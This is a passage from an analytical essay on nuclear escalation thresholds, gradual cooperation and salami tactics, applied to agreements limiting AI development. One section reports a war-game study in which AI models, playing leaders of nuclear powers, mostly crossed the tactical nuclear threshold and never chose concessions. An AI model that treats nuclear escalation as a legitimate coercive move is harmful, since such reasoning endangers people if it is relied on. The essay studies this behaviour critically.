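Brodie complained that the school relied on a "mechanical barrier" to stop escalation and neglected the wills and fears of the opponents. Its members asked whether an enemy could tell a small bomb from a large one, but never seemed to ask whether the enemy would want to use a large one. He imagined a fight over access to Berlin in which NATO, outnumbered on the ground, fires two or three nuclear weapons to show resolve. He thought the Soviet Union would dread firing back more and bigger ones, the response most people expected, because it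 had started the trouble over a limited prize and had never wanted a large war. In that case, NATO's use of nuclear weapons might check the escalation.

The best reply is that leaders often don't know what their enemy wants. Brodie asks how badly American leaders could misjudge Soviet intentions, and his Berlin plan could end in disaster if they did. He dismissed the belief that nuclear use sets off automatic escalation as mere intuition, but he had no evidence from a nuclear war for his own forecast of Soviet dismay either. A clear threshold also affects wills and fears, since it shows each side which acts the other will find most alarming. His criticism is fair when a government treats the threshold as a substitute for judging its opponent, but less fair when the government uses it to help make that judgment.

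Brodie also argued that confidence in the firebreak would encourage both sides to commit ever larger conventional forces below it. The Korean War gives his argument some support. As Schelling described it, the two armies kept to limits on territory and weapons but fought "all out" within them. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can use conventional force below the firebreak to coerce a nuclear rival if it can win on the battlefield without crossing certain thresholds and also has strong nuclear forces with which to retaliate.

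Enthoven's answer was to build up NATO's armies so that conventional attack would be unprofitable too. A large conventional war is also far less destructive than a nuclear one. Brodie countered that an expensive build-up would advertise NATO's fear of using nuclear weapons, and noted that Washington had failed to persuade its European allies to pay for one. A single high limit on AI could have the same weakness, because rivals might race up to it. Lower thresholds might slow them earlier, so this objection is stronger against one line than against several.

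Brodie's third objection was that the Soviet Union did not believe in the firebreak, and that this was lucky for the United States. Soviet military writers had derided American attempts to separate conventional from nuclear war. Brodie thought Soviet leaders backed down quickly in the Cuban crisis of 1962 because they saw any fighting as extremely dangerous, even a warning shot across the bows of a merchant ship. If they had believed in the firebreak, they might have let matters get "a good deal stickier". They also behaved more cautiously over Berlin afterwards, although their conventional forces were stronger there.

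The firebreak's supporters accepted that Soviet disbelief might help prevent a war, but thought it would make any war that broke out much more dangerous. Cuba is also weak evidence for Brodie's view, because he gave some of the credit to President Kennedy's evident resolve. Schelling doubted that official Soviet declarations showed what Soviet leaders really believed.

According to the Heritage Foundation (2025), many leaders on both sides concluded during the Cold War that they should pursue their military aims by conventional means. Watts likewise writes that Washington and Moscow came to see the firebreak as wide and worth keeping. The Soviet Union never launched the attack on Western Europe that confidence in the firebreak might have encouraged. This suggests that belief in a threshold need not destroy deterrence, though it doesn't refute Brodie, since Soviet leaders could never be sure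 that the firebreak would hold.

### Lines drawn by means or by effects

The nuclear threshold is a line drawn by means, because it depends on which weapon a side uses. A line drawn by effects would depend on how much damage the attack does. An attack can cross one of these lines but not the other. Ordinary bombs can burn down a city without crossing the nuclear threshold, while a small nuclear weapon that destroys one bridge crosses it.

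John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, thought the line between atomic weapons and all others made little sense. In February 1953 the National Security Council discussed Kaesong, a 28-square-mile sanctuary in Korea where Communist forces had massed troops under cover of armistice talks. Eisenhower suggested considering tactical atomic weapons against it. Watts records that Dulles wanted to break down this "false distinction". Eisenhower did not use atomic weapons, and Dulles's view became harder to defend as the Soviet Union gained the means to retaliate.

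Cyberattacks raise the same issue. Suppose hackers black out a city and cause as much harm as an air raid on its power stations would. If only the effects matter, the victim could reply with an air raid of its own. Farrell and Glaser (2018) describe analysts who worry that a physical attack in reply to a cyberattack could be a dangerous escalation. These analysts think governments should consider other factors besides the amount of damage, including which distinctions the two sides regard as important.

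Effects are closer to what people care about, but they lie on a continuous scale, and enemies may disagree about how much damage an attack has done. Means are usually easier to identify, but technology can make them a less reliable sign of how much harm an attack does. Watts cites a 2001 Chinese military text that describes how advanced conventional forces can achieve strategic effects similar to those of nuclear weapons without the risk of crossing the nuclear threshold.

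Limits on AI involve a similar choice. A compute threshold resembles a line drawn by means, because it restricts what goes into a model. A capability threshold is closer to a line drawn by effects. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, they can build those models without crossing the compute threshold.

### A narrowing firebreak

Technology can also make nuclear weapons more like conventional ones. Watts argued in 2013 that leaders had refrained from using nuclear weapons because the weapons' "sheer destructiveness" made them seem different in kind. If so, a very low-yield weapon threatens the threshold because it makes nuclear use look more like ordinary bombing.

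Watts's best evidence came from Russia and Pakistan. Russian doctrine envisaged using a few very small nuclear weapons to "de-escalate" a conventional war, and Pakistan was developing low-yield warheads for battlefield use. The evidence on China was thinner. Its missile force mixed nuclear and conventional weapons, and the 2001 text suggested that nuclear weapons designed to disable electronics might be used in combat. Watts admitted it was "anyone's guess" whether China's firebreak would narrow as a result. He thought America's was still wide, and that even North Korea's might be, since using a nuclear weapon would almost certainly lead to the regime's destruction.

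Watts concluded that there were many firebreaks, each specific to a particular pair of rivals and their situation. He expected nuclear use to become more likely over the next ten or twenty years. He thought that if a country used a nuclear weapon and seemed to gain by it, the world might be revolted enough to abolish nuclear weapons, or it might come to accept their limited use as normal.

*Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) describes a different source of erosion. Armed forces are linking their conventional and nuclear systems for warning, surveillance and command. This can create new opportunities to strike an enemy's strategic forces and so give each side a reason to move first in a conventional war.

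No country had broken the taboo by early 2026, though the period Watts had in mind runs until about 2033. He also has to infer leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons largely from doctrine and weapons programmes, but a government may exaggerate its readiness to use the weapons because the threat helps to deter attack. If Schelling was right that the threshold rests on shared expectations, it can survive the development of very small bombs as long as leaders expect one another to treat any nuclear explosion, however small, as crossing it.

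### AI models at the nuclear threshold

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran an experiment in which AI models recognised the nuclear threshold and usually crossed it. Three models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

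On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally moving one to three rungs higher, and only the player who took the action knew that the escalation was an accident.

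Payne adapted Kahn's ladder into thirty options. Eight were concessions, ending in complete surrender, and one was a return to the starting positions. Eleven ran from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war. The next four were nuclear signals and threats, followed by a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. The options above that were wider nuclear attacks, threats against cities and, at the top, full strategic nuclear war. Each option had a numerical value, with 450 for the first tactical strike and 1,000 for strategic war, but the models received only the descriptions, not the numbers.

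The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached four levels.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or above) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or above) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95% of the games. This figure may somewhat overstate actual use, because it counts every action valued at 450 or more, and the options at 850 and 950 are threats. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in only 17% of its open-ended games, but in all of its games with a deadline.

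Payne reports that all three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear war as different in kind, but also discussed tactical nuclear use as a legitimate way to pressure an opponent. These findings are compatible, because a player can know exactly where a line is and still expect to gain by crossing it. Schelling's two armies would each have preferred a war in which neither used gas, but Payne's rules gave his players much less reason to hold back. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities gained much less territory until one side had crossed the tactical nuclear threshold, so crossing it made later threats more valuable. In one scenario, Payne told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate.

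When one side crossed the threshold with an action at the tactical level or above, its opponent de-escalated only 18% of the time. Brodie expected the opposite in his Berlin example, though models playing a game are poor evidence of how Soviet leaders would have behaved. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing.

The models chose all-out nuclear war much less often. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached the top level twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower choice. Payne suggests that the models do have a firebreak, but that it lies between tactical nuclear use and general war. The scoring doesn't fully explain this. The game ended in mutual destruction if both sides chose the top option at once, but that option could also win territory.

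Twenty-one games are too few to give reliable rates, and newer models have since replaced all three. Still, the results contrast sharply with those of human players. In an interview with the American broadcaster WGBH, a participant in Cold War games recalled expecting it to be easy to bring the players to the brink of nuclear war, so the first game was designed to study what would happen at the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber force. After many games, little had happened there, because the players' wars rarely came close to any use of nuclear weapons.

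## How small steps can sustain restraint

When rivals rely on a single line, each has a great deal to lose if the other crosses it. Schelling (1956) suggested in *An Essay on Bargaining* that they can risk less by splitting a promise too large to trust into instalments. The strongest theoretical case for many rungs is based on this suggestion.

### Promises and threats in instalments

Schelling imagines two parties who would each send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. If one pays first, the other may keep its million, and fear of this may prevent any agreement. If they pay in a long series of small sums instead, each "can try the other's good faith for a small price". Either can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than one small payment.

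Schelling thought many agreements hold only because a cheater would lose future agreements worth more than the immediate gain. Parties to a one-off exchange can create that incentive by dividing it into a series of smaller exchanges. If they can't divide the main issue, they can first strike some minor bargains for practice. A record of successful bargains also makes the next one easier to propose, because the proposer no longer looks overeager. For this reason, Schelling thought East and West might do well to keep some minor disputes open for negotiation. If only the "ultimate issue" of territory and armaments remained, both sides might be afraid to raise it.

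Schelling applied the same reasoning to threats. A donor country that threatens to end all its aid may not be believed, because ending it would hurt both sides. Threatening a small cut for each small misuse of funds is more believable, and a few cuts will show that the donor means it. Schelling recommended this approach for acts that are a matter of degree, where it may be impossible to define a critical point clearly enough to be persuasive. AI capability seems to be such a case. He also warned that if the only available punishment is a massive one, the threatened party can resort to salami tactics, so an agreement with graded thresholds needs penalties that are graded as well.

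### A worked example

Suppose two states can each hold back from a dangerous line of work. Holding back lowers a state's payoff by 10 and raises its rival's by 15. If they promise each other restraint just once, a state's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps its promise | 5 | −10 |
| State cheats | 15 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the state gains 10 by cheating. Both therefore cheat and get nothing, although each could have had 5.

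If two states divide the promise into 20 equal steps, each loses 0.5 by honouring a step and gains 0.75 when its rival does the same, so a step that both honour leaves each 0.25 better off. A state that stops as soon as its rival cheats loses 0.5 on that step instead of 10, and the gains from two earlier steps that both honoured are enough to offset that loss.

Even with this smaller risk, a state still saves 0.5 by cheating on any one step, so honesty can be the better choice only if it protects future gains. Suppose the series is open-ended, with a chance *d* after each step that there will be another, and each state stops for good once the other cheats. (A fallback line would soften this penalty.) A state that cheats gets 0.75 once and nothing afterwards. An honest state expects 0.25 now, 0.25*d* from the next step, 0.25*d*² from the one after that and so on, which adds up to 0.25/(1 −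 *d*). Honesty therefore does at least as well as cheating if *d* is at least two thirds.

The minimum *d* of two thirds is the cost of a step divided by its benefit, 0.5/0.75. If the states repeated the undivided exchange instead, honesty would be at least as good as cheating when 5/(1 − *d*) was at least 15, which again requires *d* to be at least 10/15. Splitting leaves this ratio unchanged because it shrinks the cost and the benefit in the same proportion. But when the states would otherwise have met only once, splitting gives each of them future gains to lose by cheating. It also reduces the loss to a state whose rival cheats.

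If the series has a 95% chance of continuing after each step, it lasts 20 steps on average, and honesty is worth 5, compared with 0.75 for cheating. If the chance is 60%, honesty is worth only 0.625, so the arrangement fails no matter how many steps the states divide it into. Splitting it may still help indirectly if the steps become more frequent, because the arrangement is more likely to survive a month than a year.

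The example assumes that a state notices cheating before the next step. If cheating goes unnoticed for four steps, the cheater collects 0.75 up to four times before its rival stops, and the rival can lose 2 instead of 0.5. The condition then becomes *d*⁴ ≥ 10/15, so the chance of continuing has to be at least 90%. Smaller steps give little protection if states can take several of them before anyone finds out.

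### The problem of the last step

An agreement with exactly 20 steps has another weakness. If both states know that step 20 is the last, both will cheat on it, because neither has any later cooperation to lose. They will then cheat at step 19 too, because they expect no cooperation after it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the series never starts.

In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, the economists Admati and Perry (1991) studied this problem by modeling two partners who take turns contributing to a joint project. The partners have no enforceable contract and can't take their contributions back. Admati and Perry found that the partners may fail to complete a project even if it is worth more than it costs. The outcome is efficient if each partner contributes only after the pledges cover the whole cost. States do something similar when they write a treaty that takes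 effect only after every named state has ratified it. This protects a state from being the only one to join, but it doesn't stop anyone from cheating later.

Another remedy is a bonus for finishing. *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2005) gives an example based on a model by the economists Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews. Three players have six chips each. A player gets 10 cents for every chip she keeps, and each chip in a common pot pays each of the three players 5 cents. Once the pot holds 12 chips, it pays each player 70 cents, 10 cents more than the usual rate would give.

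If the players have only one chance to give, no one will put in more than two chips to complete the pot, so they can't reach 12. With four rounds, they can each give one chip per round, on the understanding that everyone stops if anyone falls short. A player who keeps to this earns 90 cents, while one who stops giving in the first round earns 70 and one who stops in the fourth earns 85. The bonus makes the final chip worth giving, so the reasoning that made the 20-step agreement fail no longer applies.

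Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, explain why such contributions have to be small. In their bargaining model, each concession improves what the other side would get by walking away, so a large one might give that side a reason to leave. According to Duffy and colleagues, the contribution version also needs a completion bonus, because without one nobody would make the last payment, and so nobody would make the first. Samejima (2020), in *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step*, considers a different rule change, which lets a partner commit in advance to making the final payment when that payment would finish the project.

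A series of steps can also have no last step. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. If one player cheats, the other can respond only by refusing to cooperate further, so there must always be more cooperation left to withhold. The players therefore can't move to full cooperation at once, and any cooperation that starts must keep growing without ever quite reaching its limit.

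Their exact result for the simplest case uses the same ratio as the worked example. In every period, each player bears a cost and receives a benefit, both proportional to the current level of cooperation until it is full. Let *r* be cost divided by benefit, and let *δ* be the weight a player gives to the next period relative to the present. If *δ* is greater than *r*, the best path on which both players move together reaches a share 1 − (*r*/*δ*)ᵗ of full cooperation after *t* steps. Otherwise, they never cooperate. For a cost of 10 and a benefit of 15, the formula gives these shares.

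| Weight on the next period | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26% | 78% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 22% | 39% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each step is smaller than the one before, unlike the equal steps in the worked example. The first step is big when the players are patient and tiny when they are only just patient enough. Gradualism achieves nothing below the critical ratio.

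The result is less favourable when costs and benefits change smoothly. Near full cooperation, a little more cooperation from both players brings almost no joint gain, but each player would still save a significant amount by holding back. Lockwood and Thomas show that the players then stop short of full cooperation, however patient they are. In one of their examples, where each further unit of cooperation costs more than the last, players who give the next period 0.8 times the weight of the current one never get beyond 80% of full cooperation.

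Cooperation can also become easier to sustain as it proceeds. Chisik (1998) models states that lower tariffs gradually. As firms specialise and invest for a particular trading partner, returning to high tariffs becomes more costly, so each round of cuts makes deeper cuts possible. An AI agreement might grow stronger in the same way if its early steps created something both sides would hate to lose, such as joint inspection teams or shared safety research.

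### Starting without a treaty

Rivals may be unable to negotiate even the first instalment. In the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side should begin without an agreement. Under his plan, called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, a government announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out and invites its rival to respond. If the rival does, larger steps follow. The government keeps enough military strength throughout to retaliate if the rival takes advantage. Osgood thought the government should keep taking steps for some time even without a response, since a suspicious rival may need to see several before it is convinced. In the worked example, four unanswered steps would leave the side taking them worse off by 2.

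Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, favoured a stricter kind of reciprocity, in which one side holds back only as long as the other does something comparable. He saw this in the halt to nuclear tests at the time, which no formal agreement required. Both superpowers also kept their patrolling bombers behind certain lines and refrained from jamming each other's military communications. None of this depended on good faith. He observed that ancient rulers had exchanged hostages and drunk from the same glass while still hating each other.

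But some of the essay counts against schemes with many small steps. If a government restrains itself without explanation, its rival may not recognize the offer. Suppose the United States shifted its budget towards missile submarines, which are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, and planned to continue only if Moscow made a similar change. Soviet leaders might see only a build-up. And if each side chose on its own which sizes of nuclear test to give up, their limits would probably not match. Rivals who want to proceed in small steps will probably have to negotiate them.

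Small steps can also be harder to negotiate. Almost any single measure favours one side, and Schelling thought these biases tend to cancel out in a large package. When negotiators divide the package into small pieces, each piece may be too one-sided to accept. For instance, a limit on computing power would be a bigger sacrifice for the state with more chips, while a ban on sharing model designs might be a bigger sacrifice for the state that relies on other countries' research. The two states might accept both measures together but reject either one alone. Splitting an agreement reduces what each side risks at any one time, but it can also remove the compensation that made the agreement acceptable.

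### Experiments with intermediate targets

Researchers have tested intermediate targets mainly in games where a group has to raise money together. In one game, a simplified version of climate negotiations, 57 groups of six tried to collect €120 each over ten rounds. Players could each give €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group fell short, each player had a 90% chance of losing a separate endowment. "Rich" players had €40 to spend and an endowment of €60, while "poor" players had half as much of each. Some groups also had an intermediate target of €60 by the end of round 5. If a group missed it, there was a 20% chance in each later round that every player would lose a tenth of their money.

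| Group | Reached €120 without an intermediate target | Reached €120 with one |
|---|---|---|
| Six rich players | All | All |
| Six poor players | None of 8 groups | 3 of 9 groups |
| Three rich, three poor | About 60% | About two thirds |

With the intermediate target, poor and mixed groups were significantly more likely to have raised €60 by round 5, halfway through the game. In mixed groups, rich players made up for the poor players' shortfall. Contributions fell after that. The final results improved only slightly, and with so few groups the difference for poor groups could easily be due to chance. The intermediate target also came with its own penalty, so the experiment doesn't show that a target would help without a penalty.

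Freytag, Güth and colleagues (2014), in *Is regulation by milestones efficiency enhancing?*, ran a similar game in which missing a milestone could trigger the final loss early. Milestone size had some effect, but milestones on their own did not guarantee that groups reached their targets. Normann and Rau (2015), in *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, gave pairs of players either one threshold or two. Players contributed more with two thresholds, but provision of the shared good did not improve. Rau adds in a seminar summary that the second threshold lowered players' payoffs. Letting one player move first helped more, although second movers often punished partners who had given less than half of what the threshold required.

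Duffy and colleagues tested Schelling's instalments using the game with 18 chips. Each version had 60 players, who played it 15 times in changing groups. With the completion bonus, groups gave an average of 3.02 chips when they had one round and 6.52 when they had four. More than 10% of the four-round groups with the bonus reached 12 chips, but none of the one-round groups did. Without the bonus, the averages were 2.65 and 5.16, so the extra rounds roughly doubled giving even where theory predicts that players will give nothing.

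Trust may not have caused the increase. In another version without the bonus, players had four rounds but didn't learn what the others had given until the end, so they could not test anyone's good faith. They still gave 4.15 chips on average, and the difference from 5.16 was not statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues suggest that four rounds may offer more chances to give by mistake, or that players may feel each time that the others expect something of them. However, players who could see the total responded to it. Without the bonus, they gave 34% of the time after others had just given and 9% of the time when others had not. The test had only four sessions of each version, so it casts doubt on Schelling's explanation but can't rule it out. Giving also declined with practice in every version, which is a poor sign for an agreement that has to last for years.

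Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) ran another experiment, *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, in which players could make small contributions while watching what the rest of the group did. According to Duffy and colleagues, players had 90 seconds to contribute and always gave more when they could not withdraw what they had given.

### Why AI restraint is a harder case

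Disarmament fits these models fairly well. Lockwood and Thomas give it as an example because a state that has destroyed complex weapons may find them difficult to rebuild. With AI, the violation is usually the irreversible act, since a state can end a pause at any time but can't easily unlearn how to build a model.

A state that has paused its AI work can resume it if its rival cheats, which is a stronger reply than refusing to go further. Lockwood and Thomas note that if players can withdraw their cooperation, sufficiently patient ones can reach full cooperation immediately. Their argument for gradual steps therefore gives AI rivals no reason to pause gradually. The remaining reasons are Schelling's, that small steps limit what a state can lose and let it test its rival.

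But a lasting violation may also be worth much more than a missed payment. In the worked example, a cheat gains 0.75 and the series ends. Suppose instead that the first state to cross an AI threshold gets a lead worth 6. Even with a 95% chance that the series continues, honesty is worth only 5, so the state does better by cheating. Smaller steps would help only if they also reduced the gain from crossing first. Adding levels to the agreement would not by itself reduce that gain for a state that can secretly go on to the next level.

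Restraint is also harder to observe than a payment. Two states could divide a pause by time instead of by level, for example by renewing it every three months. This resembles Schelling's series of small payments, since each state would risk only a short delay. But a payment to the Red Cross costs the donor money and leaves a receipt. A government that has no large training run ready loses nothing by waiting three months, so its rival learns little about how it will behave when it has something to lose.

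The later steps may also matter far more than the earlier ones. Schelling made a similar point about disarmament, where a few hidden weapons matter more once both sides have almost none. Suppose the last of the 20 steps accounts for half the total cost and benefit. A state that is cheated on that step loses 5, after risking less than 0.3 on each earlier step. Nineteen kept promises would then be weak evidence that the rival will keep the twentieth, because a rival planning to cheat on the last step would have good reason to keep the others.

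## How many rungs can weaken each one

Small steps limit what an honest state can lose, but they can also weaken the deterrent against cheating. If the rivals will stop again at the next threshold, a cheater no longer loses all future cooperation. Each violation may also be too small to be worth punishing, and may make the next one seem more normal.

### A place to stop makes crossing cheaper

Suppose two rivals have agreed on one line. The state that crosses it first gets a one-off advantage, the first-crossing gain. Its rival then crosses too, and from the next period on each loses *L* per period because both now face a more dangerous technology. If *d* is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present, these losses add up to *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*). The line holds if the first-crossing gain is no larger than this sum. This condition is a simple case of a general result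 about repeated games. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, summarises the result: repeated contact can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough and cheating is detected and punished well enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is 0.9, so *d*/(1 − *d*) is 9, and that each state loses 10 per period if they go from full restraint to none. A single line then deters any gain from crossing first of up to 90. If five lines divide the same change into equal steps, and the rivals stop at the next line after each crossing, each crossing makes each state lose another 2 per period, so each line deters gains only up to 18.

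This does no harm if the gains shrink too. Suppose the whole climb is worth 60 to the state that makes it first. If that gain is divided equally among the five steps, each step is worth 12, less than 18, so all five lines hold.

But part of the gain from crossing a line may stay the same however short the step is. A state that breaks an agreement by surprise may get some months of work before its rival reacts, and may attract the customers and researchers who flock to whoever is ahead. Suppose each crossing brings a fixed 10 plus 50 divided by the number of lines. A single line still holds, because a state that crosses it gains 60 and loses 90. With five lines, each crossing brings 10 + 10 = 20, and the fifth line fails because it can deter only gains of up to 18.

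The failure of the fifth line strengthens the fourth. A state that crosses the fourth line can no longer expect to stop at the fifth, so it has to count the losses from both crossings. The first loss is 18, and the second, which comes one period later, is 0.9 × 18, or 16.2. The total is about 34, well above the gain of 20, so the fourth line holds. The third line then fails because a state that crosses it can expect to stop at the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to the lines below.

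| Line | Gain from crossing | Where the rivals would stop next | Cost of crossing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 20 | Nowhere | 18 | Fails |
| Fourth | 20 | Nowhere, after the fifth line fails too | 34 | Holds |
| Third | 20 | At the fourth line | 18 | Fails |
| Second | 20 | At the fourth line, after the third fails | 34 | Holds |
| First | 20 | At the second line | 18 | Fails |

The rivals cross the first line and stop at the second. Each loses 2 per period, whereas with a single line they would have lost nothing.

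If the prize is bigger, so that the states compete for a share of 85 instead of 50, crossing a single line is worth 95. That is more than 90, so the line fails and each state loses 10 per period. With five lines, each crossing is worth 27, which is still between 18 and 34, so the rivals again cross the first line and stop at the second. They lose 2 instead of 10, so the ladder avoids the worst outcome even though it doesn't achieve the best one.

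### How many lines are too many

With the original prize of 50, the last of *n* equal lines holds if 10 + 50/*n* is no more than 90/*n*, which is true for up to four lines. More generally, the limit is the difference between the cost of the whole climb and the shared prize, divided by the fixed gain from each crossing. Halving the fixed gain to 5 would double the limit to eight.

The first line can still hold when the number of lines exceeds the limit. With six lines, each crossing is worth about 18, and each line can deter crossings worth up to 15 if the next one holds. The sixth line fails, the fifth holds, the fourth fails, and so on down to the first, which holds because both states expect the second to fail. With seven lines, the first fails again.

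Garg (2026) finds a similar pattern by a different method in *Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder*. Two players take turns climbing towards nuclear war, and whoever crosses the nuclear threshold loses. If each must climb exactly one rung at a time and the threshold is twelve rungs away, the second player makes the twelfth move and loses. Add one rung and the first player loses instead. If each may climb one or two rungs and the threshold is ten away, the second player can climb two rungs whenever the first climbs one, and one whenever the first climbs two. Each pair of moves then shortens the distance by three, from ten to seven, four and finally one, and the first player has to cross. Garg concludes that adding rungs does not steadily stabilise or destabilise a ladder.

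Garg's players must climb on every turn and can never climb down, while players in the fallback model can stay where they are. Garg's game also has no payoffs, so it can't show whether anyone would want to start. In both models, the alternating pattern depends on rivals who reason all the way to the top and count the same number of rungs. Real governments are unlikely to do either. A first line that holds only because both sides expect the second to fail is a poor basis for a treaty. Keeping to the limit of four is safer than adding a fifth line and hoping that a sixth will repair the damage.

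### What the result depends on

The example is sensitive to patience. If *d* rises from 0.9 to 0.91, each of the five lines deters a gain of just over 20, so all of them hold. Slightly more confidence among the rivals that the agreement will last could therefore matter as much as removing a line.

It also assumes that the gains from later crossings cancel out. Once the fourth line has been crossed, both states race to cross the fifth. If each is equally likely to cross it first, and the winner gains what the loser loses, neither can expect to profit from that race. But a state that gets ahead may stay ahead. If the same state were sure to cross every line first, it would gain 20 and lose 18 each time, so no line would deter it. Five lines would then lead to the worst outcome, which a single line would have prevented. AI may be closer to this case than most technologies, since a state with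 a stronger model can use it to build the next one.

Economists have found a comparable effect in employment contracts. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies firms that can reward workers with both a formal contract based on something measurable, such as sales, and an informal promise to reward work the boss judges to be good. The firm keeps the informal promise only because breaking it would damage the relationship. If the formal contract is good enough, the firm has too little to lose by breaking its word, because it can fall back on that contract. No informal promise can then survive, even one that would have been ideal for both sides.

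However, an earlier version of the paper, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), also describes the opposite effect. Better measurements can make the continuing relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more reason to keep its informal promises. A second line might help the first in the same way if preparing for it brought benefits from the start. For instance, inspectors already in place to check a higher threshold can also help check the lower one, and both states would lose that help if the agreement broke down.

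A fallback line can also make an agreement harder to police. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, detection does not have to be certain to deter a country from advancing in secret. With 12 months to catch the cheater, an average of about one detection every 31 months is enough, even though a secret advance would still succeed about 68% of the time. Such a low rate works only if failure is painful, and a fallback line can make it less painful.

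A fallback makes that gamble more attractive. Suppose that cooperation is worth 50 to a state, an undetected breakout 70, and an unrestrained race 0. If being caught leads to the race, the state gains by cheating only if its chance of success is above 71%. If being caught leads instead to a fallback agreement worth 40, that threshold drops to 33%. By the paper's formula, inspectors would then have to make findings more than three times as often to deter cheating. States may not accept that much monitoring, because each joins only if its gains from cooperating outweigh the burden of monitoring.

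### Slices too small to punish

In the model so far, crossing a line always has consequences. Salami tactics work by keeping each violation too small to provoke any. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without starting a major war, traces the term to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi. In the late 1940s he boasted that he had got his rivals to abandon their own party piece by piece, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

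In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling says that a child must have invented the tactic. He describes a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He starts to wade without going deeper, then goes a little deeper and argues that the depth averages out. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

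The parents never face a moment when the child has plainly gone too far. Schelling argued that most commitments are vague in their details, and that even firm ones don't cover violations below some threshold. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A rival can therefore test a commitment with a small violation and call it an accident if anyone resists. If no one does, the violation sets a precedent, and the next can be larger.

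A ladder of agreed thresholds removes some of this vagueness, because both sides know in advance which acts count. It does not ensure that each act is worth punishing. Suppose the whole climb would do a defender 100 units of harm, and responding to any violation would do it 15. If the climb has six equal steps, each does 16.7 units of harm, so the defender is better off responding to stop one. With seven steps, each does 14.3, so the defender is better off letting it pass. A defender who judged each step separately would let all seven pass and suffer all 100 units of harm.

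The limit is lower if responses don't always work. If a response has an even chance of reversing a violation, the defender can justify punishing three slices but not four. This matters for AI because a response can't undo what a rival's engineers have already learned.

The limit is higher, however, if the defender loses less by making smaller responses. Suppose the total harm is divided equally among the slices, and the defender loses a fixed 5 plus a tenth of one slice's harm with each response. It would then be worthwhile for the defender to punish every slice if there were up to 17 of them.

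### Counting the slices still to come

A sensible defender considers the slices together. *Salami Tactics* models a defender that gives way only if it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it expects to save. With seven slices, letting one pass saves the defender less than 1 unit, so a response is worthwhile if it also makes a further slice even 5% less likely. The table uses the same illustrative numbers to show how many further slices, on average, a response has to prevent to be worthwhile.

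| Number of slices | Harm from each | Further slices a response must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.7 | None |
| 7 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 6.5 |

This reply is strong for a ladder with seven or ten rungs but weaker for one with fifty, because the defender then has to be confident that a single response will end a long campaign.

It also runs into the problem of the last step. If both sides know that the seventh slice is the last, the defender will not accept a loss of 15 to prevent a loss of 14.3, and by backward reasoning no earlier slice is worth punishing either. This reasoning fails if neither side knows which slice is the last, or if a response changes what the attacker expects. For example, an attacker who had counted on indifference may conclude after one firm response that the defender will punish small violations even at a loss.

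The attacker has a reason to promise that each slice is the last. *Salami Tactics* finds that slicing is most attractive when retaliation would be damaging, the gain is easy to take and hard to reverse, the victim does not fear further losses, and the attacker expects further gains. Its main historical example is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. In 1810 President James Madison annexed the area around Baton Rouge after a revolt that his agents had encouraged. American forces took Mobile in 1813, and in 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized almost all the remaining Spanish forts. Madison and his successor, James Monroe, blamed much of this on rebels and overzealous subordinates. Spain ceded Florida in 1819, and in return the United States accepted a fixed border and gave up its claim to Texas, but six years later it asked Mexico to move the border.

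Spanish leaders resented the American tactics and called them Machiavellian. They gave way because they might have lost the rest of their collapsing empire in a war. Anticipating future slices doesn't help a defender who would lose more by responding than by giving up every slice. The study's cases were chosen because they fitted the conditions of its model, so they show how slicing can succeed but not how often it does.

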